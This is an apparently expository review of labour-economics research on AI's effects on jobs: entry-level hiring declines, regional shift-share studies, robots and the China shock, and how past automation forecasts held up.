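Interest rates make almost no difference here, but Frank and colleagues found that, in their data, the unemployment risk of occupations exposed to AI follows the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main policy rate. Once they account for that rate, the period after ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing more.

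Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the occupations that lost young workers had reacted strongly to interest rates before 2020. They acknowledge that their measure mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt software firms and banks. Frank and colleagues tested whether the gap in unemployment risk moved with the national interest rate. Many other things changed while that rate was climbing, and any of them would fit the gap about as well. The period since rates came down is more informative, and the gap for young workers has kept widening in that time. Interest rates therefore seem to explain the 2022 rise in claims better than they explain the lack of entry-level jobs in 2026.

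Remote work explains a little of the payroll result. Young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists, so remote work can't be the whole cause.

The education result is the most troublesome. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate by half or more, and what remains isn't statistically significant in the sample that starts in 2021. The smaller estimate is better if something other than AI has hurt educated young people, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. But if AI harms their job prospects by replacing what they learn in college, controlling for education also removes some of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, from 9 to 18 points in their main sample. A forecast based on this study should include the whole range.

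Another, simpler explanation is that firms of every kind have stopped both hiring and firing, which protects people who already have jobs and hurts those looking for their first, with or without AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, report similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and unexposed workers depend on new hiring to a more similar extent. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a hiring freeze could still have hit offices harder than building sites.

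### Hiring in government records

Government data don't depend on which firms are ADP clients. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses records that match employees to employers. These records give a worker's industry but not occupation, so the paper compares groups such as insurance firms in Ohio by how exposed their industry is to AI. After adjusting for other factors, it finds that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of these groups fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring, and the pattern appeared in most sectors.

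Tucker estimates that changes in interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Some of the comparisons also show trends shifting around the start of the pandemic, as the payroll records do. Hiring fell sharply as soon as ChatGPT appeared. That timing is a little awkward for the AI explanation, though it looks like strong evidence, because nearly a year later only 3.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Either employers froze hiring in anticipation of AI, or something else changed at the same time.

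By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because new hires were being divided by a smaller number of young employees. An analyst who looked at the rate alone would have concluded that the problem was over.

Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, also found changes mainly in hiring, in their case among workers of all ages. The two Federal Reserve economists combined exposure scores with the share of job postings that mention AI skills and tracked how people moved between jobs and unemployment. Since language models arrived, workers in jobs high on both measures have become less likely to find a job while unemployed or to switch employers, and these declines have been larger than for other workers. Their risk of losing a job has changed about as much as other workers' risk.

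Slower hiring can raise unemployment even if nobody loses a job who wouldn't have lost it anyway. In the simple model that Ahn and Carollo build on, the unemployment rate settles at:

unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

If employed people have a 1% chance of losing their job each month and unemployed people have a 24% chance of finding one, unemployment settles at 4.0%. If the chance of finding a job falls to 21%, unemployment rises to 4.5% with no increase in layoffs. Using the long-run trends in these rates for each group, Ahn and Carollo estimate that the unemployment rate the economy tends toward in normal times has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since language models arrived. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain, and they see recent signs of recovery in hiring for the workers most affected.

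Some of the adjustment doesn't appear in employment figures at all. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, had a language model rate the tasks described in 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They then split the change in average exposure into parts, in the same way that one can split a change in a place's exposure:

change in average exposure = effect of advertising different jobs + effect of changing the tasks within jobs + effect of both together

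Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the most exposed jobs, and 39% came from employers rewriting the tasks within jobs. A fixed score for each occupation captures only the first change. If a firm still hires junior analysts but now asks them to meet clients instead of drafting reports, those jobs still have high national exposure scores.

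### Fewer young workers, about the same number of jobs

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) looks for the effect in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It rates each occupation's exposure to four kinds of AI, namely the AI available before ChatGPT, chatbots, models that reason through problems in steps, and agents that act on their own. It then tests whether the occupations whose exposure grew most changed differently from other occupations between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. Starting in 2023 keeps the pandemic out of the comparison.

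An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, about the gap between a typical office support job and a typical computer job, was associated with a fall of about 1.9% in total employment, which isn't distinguishable from zero, and no clear change in unemployment. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations, which helps explain why total employment changed little. The same method found no comparable changes in 2017–2022.

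Most of the missing young workers had no college degree. The decline was concentrated in office support, especially customer service, rather than in the technical jobs where AI improved most. This differs from the usual account, which focuses on computer science graduates. It also weakens an argument in *Class of 2026*, by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank. EPI concludes that AI probably isn't the driver of rising youth unemployment because unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees. But if AI is replacing customer service agents, young people without degrees are the ones who would suffer. However, Dominski and colleagues found no rise in unemployment among young people who had already held jobs in these occupations, so EPI's figures must partly reflect something else.

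Controlling for remote work makes more difference here than in the payroll records. It reduces the decline among young workers by about two-fifths, and the remaining decline is only weakly significant.

A 2025 version of this study, by Dominski and Lee, reported that higher exposure was associated with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Other papers, including that of Chen and colleagues, cite those results, but the current version supersedes them and withdraws many of them. With rebuilt scores, more data and tests on earlier years, it finds a fall in employment only among workers under 30. The rise in unemployment still appears when the comparison starts in late 2022, but a similar rise appears when it starts during the pandemic recovery, before ChatGPT existed.

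### How large an effect a null result can hide

A result that isn't distinguishable from zero may mean there is no effect, or that the data are too noisy to show one. Dominski and colleagues' estimate for total employment is −1.9% for each standard deviation of exposure, with a standard error of 1.45. The 95% confidence interval, roughly two standard errors either way, runs from about −4.7% to +0.9%. The data are therefore consistent with a small gain, no change, or a loss of nearly 5%.

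Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. By the usual rule, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, which here is about 4%. If AI had reduced employment in exposed jobs by 2%, this study would probably have missed it.

Meng and Chen asked how much job loss the best-known null results rule out. Surveys indicate that between late 2024 and mid-2026, US workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours using generative AI and saved 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours by doing so, or a bit more than a third of an hour for each hour of use. Meng and Chen considered an extreme case in which employers turn every saved hour into fewer jobs. In that case, employment would fall by 0.36 for each unit of work time spent using AI.

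They re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, which had found no link between exposure and employment. Its confidence interval allows a fall of up to 0.39, slightly more than the extreme case. For a similar study by Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll paper, the limit is 0.45 and the extreme case is 0.35. So neither null result rules out that employers have already converted all the time saved into lower employment. This doesn't show that they have, and the calculation depends on assumptions, above all that hours of AI use rise in proportion to an occupation's exposure.

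The calculation also limits how large job losses could be so far. If AI accounts for about 5% of work time, a response of 0.39 means a loss of about 2% of jobs. On the same assumptions, a much larger loss would have shown up in the data. Digital Planet's central forecast of about 6% within two to five years is therefore well above any loss these data suggest so far, though it could still come true if use of AI grows quickly.

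### Evidence from Britain and the Nordic countries

British data suggest the opposite trend from the American payroll records. Serôdio's *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, published by the policy group British Progress, finds that occupations near the top of the exposure ranking grew 1.7% to 6.1% faster after ChatGPT's release than those near the bottom. The figures run to March 2026 and cover workers of all ages. Programmer employment is below its 2023 peak but still above its 2004–2019 trend.

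Serôdio doesn't attribute this growth to AI, because the exposed occupations were already growing faster before 2022. Part of the difference also comes from the less exposed group, because Britain has lost jobs in construction, factories and warehouses. Planning approvals in England have fallen by about 37% since 2019, which reduces the need for workers such as bricklayers. If AI had eliminated some office jobs in Britain, the decline in building work could have hidden the loss. Forecasters should always look at the two groups separately before trusting the difference between them.

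Totals for all ages can also hide losses among the youngest workers, as they do in the United States. According to Dominski and colleagues, British work by Klein Teeselink found sizable declines among young workers in exposed occupations, while Nordic studies based on government records show little effect on the young. Frank and colleagues report that almost everyone in Danish workplaces that support chatbots uses them, yet earnings haven't measurably changed. Meng and Chen add that a decline in Danish data isn't concentrated in the workplaces that encourage AI use, where one would expect it if AI were responsible.

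Comparing employers in this way should be a stronger test than comparing occupations, but it can still confuse cause and effect. Serôdio describes research on 21,600 US firms in which the heaviest spenders on AI increased their headcount by about 10% relative to firms that hadn't adopted it. AI may have helped them grow, or firms that were growing anyway may have had more money to spend on it.

### What national data show about places

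If the payroll pattern does reflect AI, the first people affected are those looking for their first office job. They may not be concentrated where most exposed adults work. A city that attracts graduates to banks and consultancies would see fewer arrivals, but its unemployment rate might not change, because graduates who never moved there aren't counted in it. The survey evidence points instead to towns where call centers and back offices hire local people without degrees.

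Either way, the effect on a local total would be small so far. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 hold 10% of a city's jobs, slightly more than in the payroll sample, and 57% of those workers are in the two most exposed quintiles, as in that sample in 2022. A shortfall of 21 percentage points comes to 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or 1.2% of all jobs. In a city with 500,000 jobs, that is 6,000 fewer young workers after three and a half years, and older workers may have filled some of those jobs. Ordinary changes in the local economy could easily hide a difference of that size, so total employment is the wrong series to watch for this effect.

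Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a rough geographical breakdown. In the most exposed quintile, employment of young workers fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least. These differences don't establish that adoption causes the losses, because states with a lot of Claude use are mostly states with a lot of programmers, and a slump in technology hiring for any other reason would produce much the same pattern.

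In the insurance records, Frank and colleagues found no national worsening after ChatGPT's release, but the risk of unemployment in computer and mathematical jobs rose afterward in a few states, including Alaska, California and Washington. They concede that the timing can't rule out AI as a cause in those states. California's figures need particular care because it is one of four states that account for most of the gaps in the records.

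Few sources give age, occupation and a small area together.

| Source | Smallest area in the study | Age | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls, used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Four regions and groups of states | Yes | Detailed |
| Insurance claims, used by Frank and colleagues | State | No | 22 broad groups |
| Matched employer records, used by Tucker | State | Yes | No, industry only |
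| Household survey, used by Dominski and colleagues | Whole country | Yes | Detailed |

The household survey is too small to break down by state, occupation and age at once. It reaches about 60,000 households a month, so a state with 2% of the population would supply about 1,200. Those households would include perhaps 70 workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, too few to detect even a 19% decline with any confidence. ADP's data covers enough workers for a finer breakdown, but the researchers' copy doesn't identify firms, so they can't check whether the employers that stopped hiring were the ones using AI.

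The records behind Tucker's study are probably the most useful for a single city or county, since the Census Bureau also publishes county figures from them by age and industry. A forecaster could compare hires of 22-to-24-year-olds in local finance, information and professional firms with hires of older workers in the same industries, and then with hires of young people in less exposed industries nearby. The comparison should include the number of hires as well as the hiring rate, and start no later than 2018 so that the pandemic boom is visible. The main drawback is delay. Tucker's 2026 paper uses data that end in the second quarter of 2025.

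## Estimating effects on whole local economies

When AI replaces office jobs in a city, total employment there can still rise, or it can fall by many more jobs than AI replaced. Suppose a metropolitan area has 100,000 working-age adults, 75,000 of them employed, and an insurer there uses AI to cut 1,000 claims jobs. The table shows how the employment rate, the share of working-age residents with a job, depends on what else happens.

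| What else happens | Employed residents | Working-age residents | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74,000 | 100,000 | 74.0% |
| Lower spending costs 400 more jobs in shops and restaurants | 73,600 | 100,000 | 73.6% |
| Half of the displaced workers turn out to live in another area | 74,500 | 100,000 | 74.5% |
| All the displaced workers move away | 74,000 | 99,000 | 74.7% |
| Other local firms use AI to win customers and hire 1,200 residents | 75,200 | 100,000 | 75.2% |

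The employment rate looks better if the displaced workers move away, even though the area has lost 1,000 people and their spending. It can also rise while the former claims workers remain out of work, because the growing firms may hire other people. Occupation data can't show which outcome is likely, so economists compare total employment across many places.

### The shift-share method

Economists rarely know how many robots or AI systems each local economy uses, so they estimate it from the local mix of industries with a shift-share measure:

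exposure of a place = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × national change in that industry)

The formula is similar to the one used for exposure maps, but it weights a change that has already happened, such as a rise in the share of firms using AI, instead of a score for what AI could do. Suppose there are two towns of equal size and three industries.

| Industry | National rise in share of firms using AI | Share of jobs in Harborview | Share of jobs in Milltown |
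|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 20 points | 30% | 5% |
| Manufacturing | 8 points | 10% | 40% |
| Other services | 4 points | 60% | 55% |

Harborview's exposure is (0.30 × 20) + (0.10 × 8) + (0.60 × 4) = 9.2 points, and Milltown's is 6.4. If the employment rate fell by 1.5 points in Harborview and by 0.1 in Milltown, then 2.8 points of additional exposure went with a fall of 1.4 points, or half a point for each point of exposure. Real studies estimate that ratio, β, from hundreds of places at once:

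change in employment rate = α + β × exposure + effects of other local differences + error

A booming city often buys new technology and hires people at the same time, so comparing employment with actual local use of the technology can make the technology look harmless. Researchers therefore predict each place's adoption from things a recent local boom can't have influenced, such as which industries the place had decades ago and how fast those industries adopted the technology in other countries. Economists call such a predictor an instrument.

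Exposed places may still have been changing for other reasons. Harborview's banks, for example, might have been closing branches because customers had moved online. Researchers control for known differences between places and check for a pre-trend, but that check can't detect another change that began at the same time as the technology. A large number of places can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. A study may cover 722 commuting zones, but if it has data for only 19 industries, researchers have only 19 separate national changes to learn from.

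The other main problem is that β measures a relative effect. Harborview did 1.4 points worse than Milltown, but the gap would have been the same if Harborview's employment rate had risen by 0.5 points and Milltown's by 1.9. Anything that affects all places equally, such as higher national income, ends up in α and drops out of the comparison. As in comparisons of occupations, the gap also counts a job twice if it moves from Harborview to Milltown.

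### Industrial robots

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo applied this method to US factories. According to NBER's summary, *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market*, they measured how quickly 19 industries in other countries adopted robots between 1990 and 2007, then estimated each US commuting zone's exposure from the industries located there.

One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Employment and wages in the most exposed zones had not followed different trends before 1990. In the 2017 version of the paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo also reported that the effect of robots was distinct from the effects of imports, offshoring and other computer equipment.

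Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* gives the national loss as about 3.3 workers per robot. If 60% of people have jobs, 1,000 workers correspond to about 1,670 people, and 0.2% of 1,670 is 3.3. The loss is a net figure for all jobs, so it includes shop assistants who lost work because factory families spent less and subtracts anyone hired because a factory grew.

The national number also depends on a model of how local economies trade with one another, because comparing places gives only relative effects. The 2017 version estimated a local loss of 5.6 workers per robot. That figure and the national loss of 3.3 come from different versions of the study, so the difference of 2.3 is not a reliable estimate of the jobs each robot created in other places.

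### AI before ChatGPT

Two studies have applied the method to AI. Neither tests generative AI, because their data end before ChatGPT's release.

*The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses a Census Bureau survey of firms to measure adoption of five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2024) infers adoption from the growth of occupations in which employers most often ask for machine-learning and data-analysis software in job advertisements. Those occupations' share of US employment stayed near 0.14% in the 2000s and passed 0.2% by 2020.

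| | Huang | Bonfiglioli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010–2021 | 2000–2020, in two decades |
| Places | 722 commuting zones | 722 commuting zones |
| Industries | 47 | 188 |
| Instrument | Local industries in 1990 and adoption in the European Union | Local industries in 1980 and national growth in AI-related jobs |
| Employment rate where AI adoption was one standard deviation higher | 0.98 points lower | 1 point lower |
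| Ages with the clearest losses | 16–25 and over 45 | 25–44 |

In Huang's study, the employment rate fell by 1.25 percentage points more over 11 years in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. For every million working-age adults, that difference would mean 12,500 fewer people in work. Bonfiglioli and colleagues estimate that the average zone's employment rate would have grown by 0.6 percentage points more without any AI adoption, though they warn that this figure isn't a true counterfactual.

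The studies measure AI very differently, so their agreement on size is encouraging, but AI may not have caused the whole gap. Huang's main coefficient implies that one more adopting firm in every thousand lowers the local employment rate by 0.75 points relative to other places. In an area with a thousand firms and 27,000 working-age adults, that would be about 200 jobs. The measure averages five technologies, so the one firm could represent up to five firms using one technology each, or about 40 jobs per firm. Even that seems like a lot for the AI of that time, unless most adopters were large employers. The exposure measure probably also captures other changes in the same industries.

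Huang checked for earlier trends and found no significant link between exposure to AI in 2010–2021 and employment changes in 1980–2010. The test's 95% confidence interval is consistent with a steady earlier decline that would explain about a third of the later effect, but not with one that would explain all of it. Because the test treats the 30 years as one period, it could miss a decline that began in the 2000s.

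Bonfiglioli and colleagues found no significant earlier trend either, and their result survived controls for Chinese imports, robots, computers, software and offshoring. They also tested their main assumption, that a zone's industry mix has no direct effect on employment. They calculated that this direct effect would have to be at least 60% as large as that of a comparable rise in AI adoption to make their estimate indistinguishable from zero. That is reassuring, but the size of the estimate depends heavily on the method. It is nearly seven times as large with the instrument as in a plain comparison of AI adoption and employment. The researchers attribute this gap to booming places adopting more AI, which hides much of the harm in the plain comparison.

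The results also suggest that losses spread between industries. Nearly all the effect comes from AI adoption outside manufacturing, yet 45% of the lost employment is in manufacturing. The losses may have spread because industries buy from one another and workers move between them. Alternatively, the zones adopting AI may have been losing factories for reasons the controls don't capture.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that about 75% of the fall in employment appeared as more people outside the labor force, and only 25% as higher unemployment. The official unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so anyone relying on it to track local job losses would have missed most of the fall.

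The studies are less useful for predicting who will lose work. They disagree about how the effects differ by age, perhaps partly because Huang divided each age group's employment by that group's population, while Bonfiglioli and colleagues divided it by the population of all ages. Huang found losses in manufacturing and in a broad group of lower-skilled services that includes retail, but no clear effect in finance, professional services and health care, which is nearly the opposite of the pattern in current maps of AI exposure.

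A 2025 revision by Huang added a model of trade between regions to estimate the national effect. In the model, if AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by 27%, one more adopting firm per thousand raises the national employment rate by 0.14 percentage points, even though more exposed places still do worse than others. If the savings are small, the same adoption lowers the national rate by up to 0.20 points, which is the problem of so-so automation. Local comparisons alone can't show which case applies.

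### Evidence since ChatGPT

There is much less evidence on how generative AI affects whole local economies, and some of it suggests gains. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2025 study by Johnston and Makridis found that employment and total wages rose on average in more exposed sectors but declined where AI directly substituted for workers. Christos Makridis, of Arizona State University, writes that the gains were concentrated in states with more efficient labor markets. In related work with economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, he measured how many workers use AI daily or several times a week and found that more frequent use was associated with higher output and employment.

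Those results are consistent with productive firms expanding and hiring, but they may also reflect the booming-city problem. A state total can also rise while one of its counties declines, so a gain for Illinois would be weak evidence of a gain in Springfield.

A county-level test would also have difficulty detecting job losses from AI because most counties are about equally exposed. Brookings' average exposure scores are 35% for highly urban counties and 30% for rural ones. If AI eliminated a share of each county's jobs equal to 6% of its exposure score, highly urban counties would lose 2.1% of their jobs and rural counties 1.8%. The country would lose about 2% of its jobs, but the gap between the two groups would be only 0.3 percentage points, which ordinary local changes could easily hide. Finding no difference between more and less exposed counties would therefore be weak evidence that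 AI had done no national harm.

A researcher could improve the odds of detecting an effect by comparing places with extreme industry mixes, such as San Jose and farming counties. But those places differ in so many other ways that it becomes even harder to separate the effect of AI from earlier trends.

### How long a concentrated loss can last

The best evidence on how long local damage lasts comes from Chinese import competition. Economists once expected workers to move between industries and regions until wages evened out, which would spread the harm from imports thinly across the country. A furniture worker in Hickory, North Carolina, would suffer little more than a similarly skilled service worker in Houston.

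Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that this mostly didn't happen. They estimated each commuting zone's exposure by weighting the growth of Chinese imports in each industry by that industry's share of local jobs. As an instrument, they used China's exports to eight other rich countries, which changes in US demand are less likely to affect. The surge in imports levelled off around 2010, so they could follow places for nearly a decade afterwards.

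Employment was still lower in the exposed places in 2019. Over the full period, import competition reduced manufacturing employment by an estimated 1.54% of the working-age population. About 86% of that loss, or 1.3 percentage points, appeared as a lower overall employment rate. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and US-born adults aged 25 to 39, and government benefits replaced little of the lost income. Other research found that house prices and tax revenue fell in exposed places. Lower revenue can lead to worse public services, which give employers another reason to go elsewhere.

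Shocks other than trade can also do long-lasting damage to local economies. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that places dependent on coal still had lower employment rates more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980. Areas that the 2007–2009 recession hit hardest were still behind ten years after it ended.

A later study, *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), used records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, the exposed places gained more than enough jobs outside manufacturing to replace the factory jobs they had lost. But many of the new jobs were in lower-paying services such as retail and hospitality, and former factory workers took few of them. Nearly all of the recovery came from young adults and immigrants taking their first US jobs in those areas. The original workers mostly stayed in the area and kept working, but on average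 they did not make up their lost earnings.

A place can regain the number of jobs it lost while its employment rate falls. Suppose a town has 10,000 working-age adults and 7,000 jobs, all held by residents. It loses 500 factory jobs and gains 600 service jobs, while its working-age population grows to 10,500. The number of jobs rises to 7,100, but the employment rate falls from 70% to 67.6%. A forecast of local decline would be right about the employment rate but wrong about the number of jobs, so forecasters have good reason to name the measure in advance.

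### Whether office cities would recover faster

The damage from Chinese imports was worst in places with few college graduates and in places that depended on a few industries. Most of the heavily exposed areas were in the Southeast and Midwest, outside the large metropolitan areas. San Jose, Washington and New York have many graduates, and New York in particular has a wide range of employers.

An earlier trade shock is a closer match for such cities. Between 1975 and 1985, Japanese exports of cars and other durable goods surged. Autor, Dorn and Hanson note that the most exposed US areas were relatively rich and educated and produced many patents, and that researchers found no effect on their overall employment rates. That is probably the best historical reason to expect large office cities to cope. But one study of the same shock found that employment in the exposed areas fell for Black workers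 while it rose for white workers.

Office workers' mobility should help too. Many workers in at-risk entry-level jobs are in their twenties, and young adults were among the few who left areas exposed to Chinese imports. But moving helps less if AI displaces office workers in every city at once, whereas a laid-off furniture worker could in principle move to a city that made no furniture.

A varied economy may protect a city less from AI than it did from imports. Chinese competition hit particular industries, so a city with hospitals, banks and universities was fairly safe. AI affects particular kinds of work, and hospitals, banks and universities all employ billing clerks and administrators, so a city with dozens of industries can still depend heavily on office work.

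Local spending could also fall further for each job lost, because a software developer's salary supports more restaurant meals and home repairs than a factory wage does. But while imports moved production to another country, a local firm that uses AI well may keep its work in the city and sell more of it elsewhere. San Jose's software companies have customers worldwide, so cheaper software could bring the city new business even while each project needs fewer programmers.

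Places exposed to Chinese import competition regained jobs only after that competition stopped intensifying, which took about a decade. But AI systems are still improving quickly, so a city that has adjusted to one generation of tools may soon have to adjust to the next.

Smaller office centers such as Springfield and Laramie resemble the old factory towns more closely, because each depends on one large public employer. But a state government or a university is unlikely to shut overnight, as a furniture plant can. Either would more likely cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled, which spares current employees but leaves fewer openings for future local applicants.

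## How earlier forecasts turned out

Researchers have published automation forecasts since 2013, so several are old enough to check. The results for occupations are broadly consistent. Jobs with high risk scores usually grew more slowly than others, but the scores explain only a small part of the differences in growth, and simpler methods predicted growth at least as well. Hardly anyone has checked the forecasts for towns and cities.

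### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster ranks six towns by how much automation will hurt employment, with 1 as the worst hit. Ten years later, the towns' actual job growth gives a second ranking. A third ranking uses only each town's job growth in the decade before the forecast.

| Town | Forecast | Growth in the decade before | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 5 |
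| R | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| T | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| U | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The rank correlation depends on d, the difference between a town's two ranks, and n, the number of towns:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For the forecast, Σd² is 18, so the correlation is 0.49. Counting correct picks gives a similar impression. The forecaster named P and Q as the two worst towns, but R and P did worst, so half the picks were right, compared with a third expected from random picks.

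The forecast looks less useful when compared with the simple rule that past growth continues. That rule's predictions have a rank correlation of 0.66 with what happened, and it correctly identifies both of the worst towns. A forecast that does worse than this rule can still be useful if combining it with past growth improves the prediction. The fairest test is therefore how much adding the forecast improves a simple method's predictions.

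### Frey and Osborne's scores against job growth

In *Behind the headline number* (2019), Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, compared Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities with US employment growth in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018, giving large occupations more weight. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The full probabilities predicted growth better than the high-risk label did. Employment in an occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less over the five years than in one with a probability of 0.

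The simple method was a classification that labor economists have used since 2003. It sorts jobs by whether the work follows set procedures and whether it is mainly mental or manual.

| Information used | Variation in job growth explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's high-risk label | 1.2% |
| Frey and Osborne's probability | 2.4% |
| Routine and manual categories | 8.2% |
| Categories and probability together | 8.4% |

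Routine mental work, such as clerical and sales jobs, grew by about 1%, while the other three categories grew by 11% to 12%. Adding Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the categories improved the prediction by only 0.2 percentage points, largely because the two methods overlap. Frey and Osborne classed 81% of routine mental jobs as high risk, compared with 12% of non-routine mental jobs. The best of these predictions explained less than a tenth of the variation.

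Frey and Osborne's argument may have been better than their scores. They argued that work with irregular objects and awkward spaces would be hard to automate, but they gave higher probabilities of automation to occupations that require manual dexterity. Coelli and Borland suspect that the hand labels caused this mismatch. Those labels marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, even though their O*NET tasks include interviewing staff and advising managers. Actual growth fitted the argument somewhat better. Occupations that needed the least dexterity and perception grew 6.3 points less than those in the middle, though occupations that needed the most didn't grow more than the middle group.

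A later check found Frey and Osborne's forecast slightly more accurate. ITIF's *Oops*, a 2022 article from a Washington technology-policy think tank, found a correlation of about −0.26 between their risk scores and job growth from 2013 to the end of 2021. The scores therefore account for about 7% of the variation in job growth. If scores and growth are roughly normally distributed, the scores would correctly predict which of two randomly chosen occupations grew faster about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

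ITIF also cites two occupations that the forecast got wrong. Employment of insurance underwriters, who had the highest risk score, rose by 16.4%, and employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9%. Such examples are easy to find when a correlation is this weak, so they add little to the correlation itself. Examples that fit the forecast are just as easy to find, such as telemarketers, who were near the top of the risk list and lost about half their jobs in the decade to 2018.

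Frey and Osborne's 47% is an estimate of how much employment computers could technically replace over an unspecified period of "perhaps a decade or two". The headline on ITIF's article treats it as a forecast of job losses, but as Coelli and Borland acknowledge, Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". The growth in total US employment since 2013 therefore doesn't refute their estimate.

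This defense doesn't cover the ranking, because Frey and Osborne also wrote that their probabilities could serve as a rough timeline, with the highest-scoring occupations likely to be automated "relatively soon". Coelli and Borland tested only whether the probabilities predicted differences in growth at all, which is a fair test of that claim, although 2018 was early in the period. The 47% itself is almost impossible to test because it is a claim about potential with no fixed date. For the same reason, a government can't use it to decide which workers to help first.

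### The occupations that commentators named

In a 2022 review for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel collected the 27 occupations that four widely cited works on automation had given as examples of jobs at risk. They accounted for about a fifth of US jobs. Total employment in them grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly more than the 6.6% for all jobs. Of the 26 occupations with figures for the whole period, 12 shrank, but only seven by more than 5%.

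The Bureau's projection of 7.8% growth for the whole group looks almost exactly right, but its projections for single occupations were often far off.

| Occupation | Growth, 1999–2009 | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Reporters and news analysts | −20% | −6% | −28% |
| Ticket agents | −36% | +8% | −21% |
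| Loan officers | +49% | +10% | −4% |
| Customer service representatives | +23% | +18% | +32% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +22% | +49% |

The errors canceled out because the Bureau expected too many programmers and too few customer service representatives. This kind of luck can make a national forecast more accurate, but it can't help a forecast for a town that depends on one call center.

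For the 25 occupations with comparable data in Handel's figures, the Bureau's projections did no better than the rule that past growth continues. Growth in 1999–2009 has a rank correlation of 0.74 with growth in 2008–18, compared with 0.59 for the projections. Using the rule would have correctly identified four of the five occupations that shrank most, compared with three using the projections. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because the decade it uses overlaps the predicted period by one year. The sample is also small, and it is unusual because the occupations were chosen as examples.

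The rule works because occupations usually decline for a long time. Handel found 81 occupations that lost more than 45% of their jobs between 1999 and 2018. These employed about 6% of workers in 1999 and included word processors and typists (down 80%), telephone operators (down 90%) and data entry keyers (down 66%). Most of the losses came from older technology, such as personal computers, whose effects were still spreading decades later. Telemarketing declined more because of caller ID and "do not call" lists than because of automation, according to the Bureau's research.

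The rule can't predict a turning point, though. It would have put loan officers among the fastest-growing occupations just before their numbers began to fall. Forecasts based on AI's abilities are meant to catch these cases, so it would be useful to score them separately on occupations whose growth changed direction, which none of these reviews does.

### What the OECD found in 21 countries

The OECD estimated that 14% of jobs in its member countries were at high risk of automation, using a 2012 survey in which workers described their tasks. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (OECD, 2021) compared the estimated risk with employment growth from 2012 to 2019 in 38 groups of occupations across 21 countries. Employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the other half. The OECD concluded that its estimates had been good predictors.

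Occupations grew by 12% on average, with small and large ones weighted equally, while total employment rose by 8.4%. The 6% and 18% figures are also equally weighted averages, so a few small occupations could have greatly affected the gap between them.

Some predictions were also far off. Food preparation assistants ranked highest for risk, with half their jobs rated high-risk, but they were the second-fastest-growing group, behind computing professionals. Assemblers also ranked near the top and grew faster than average.

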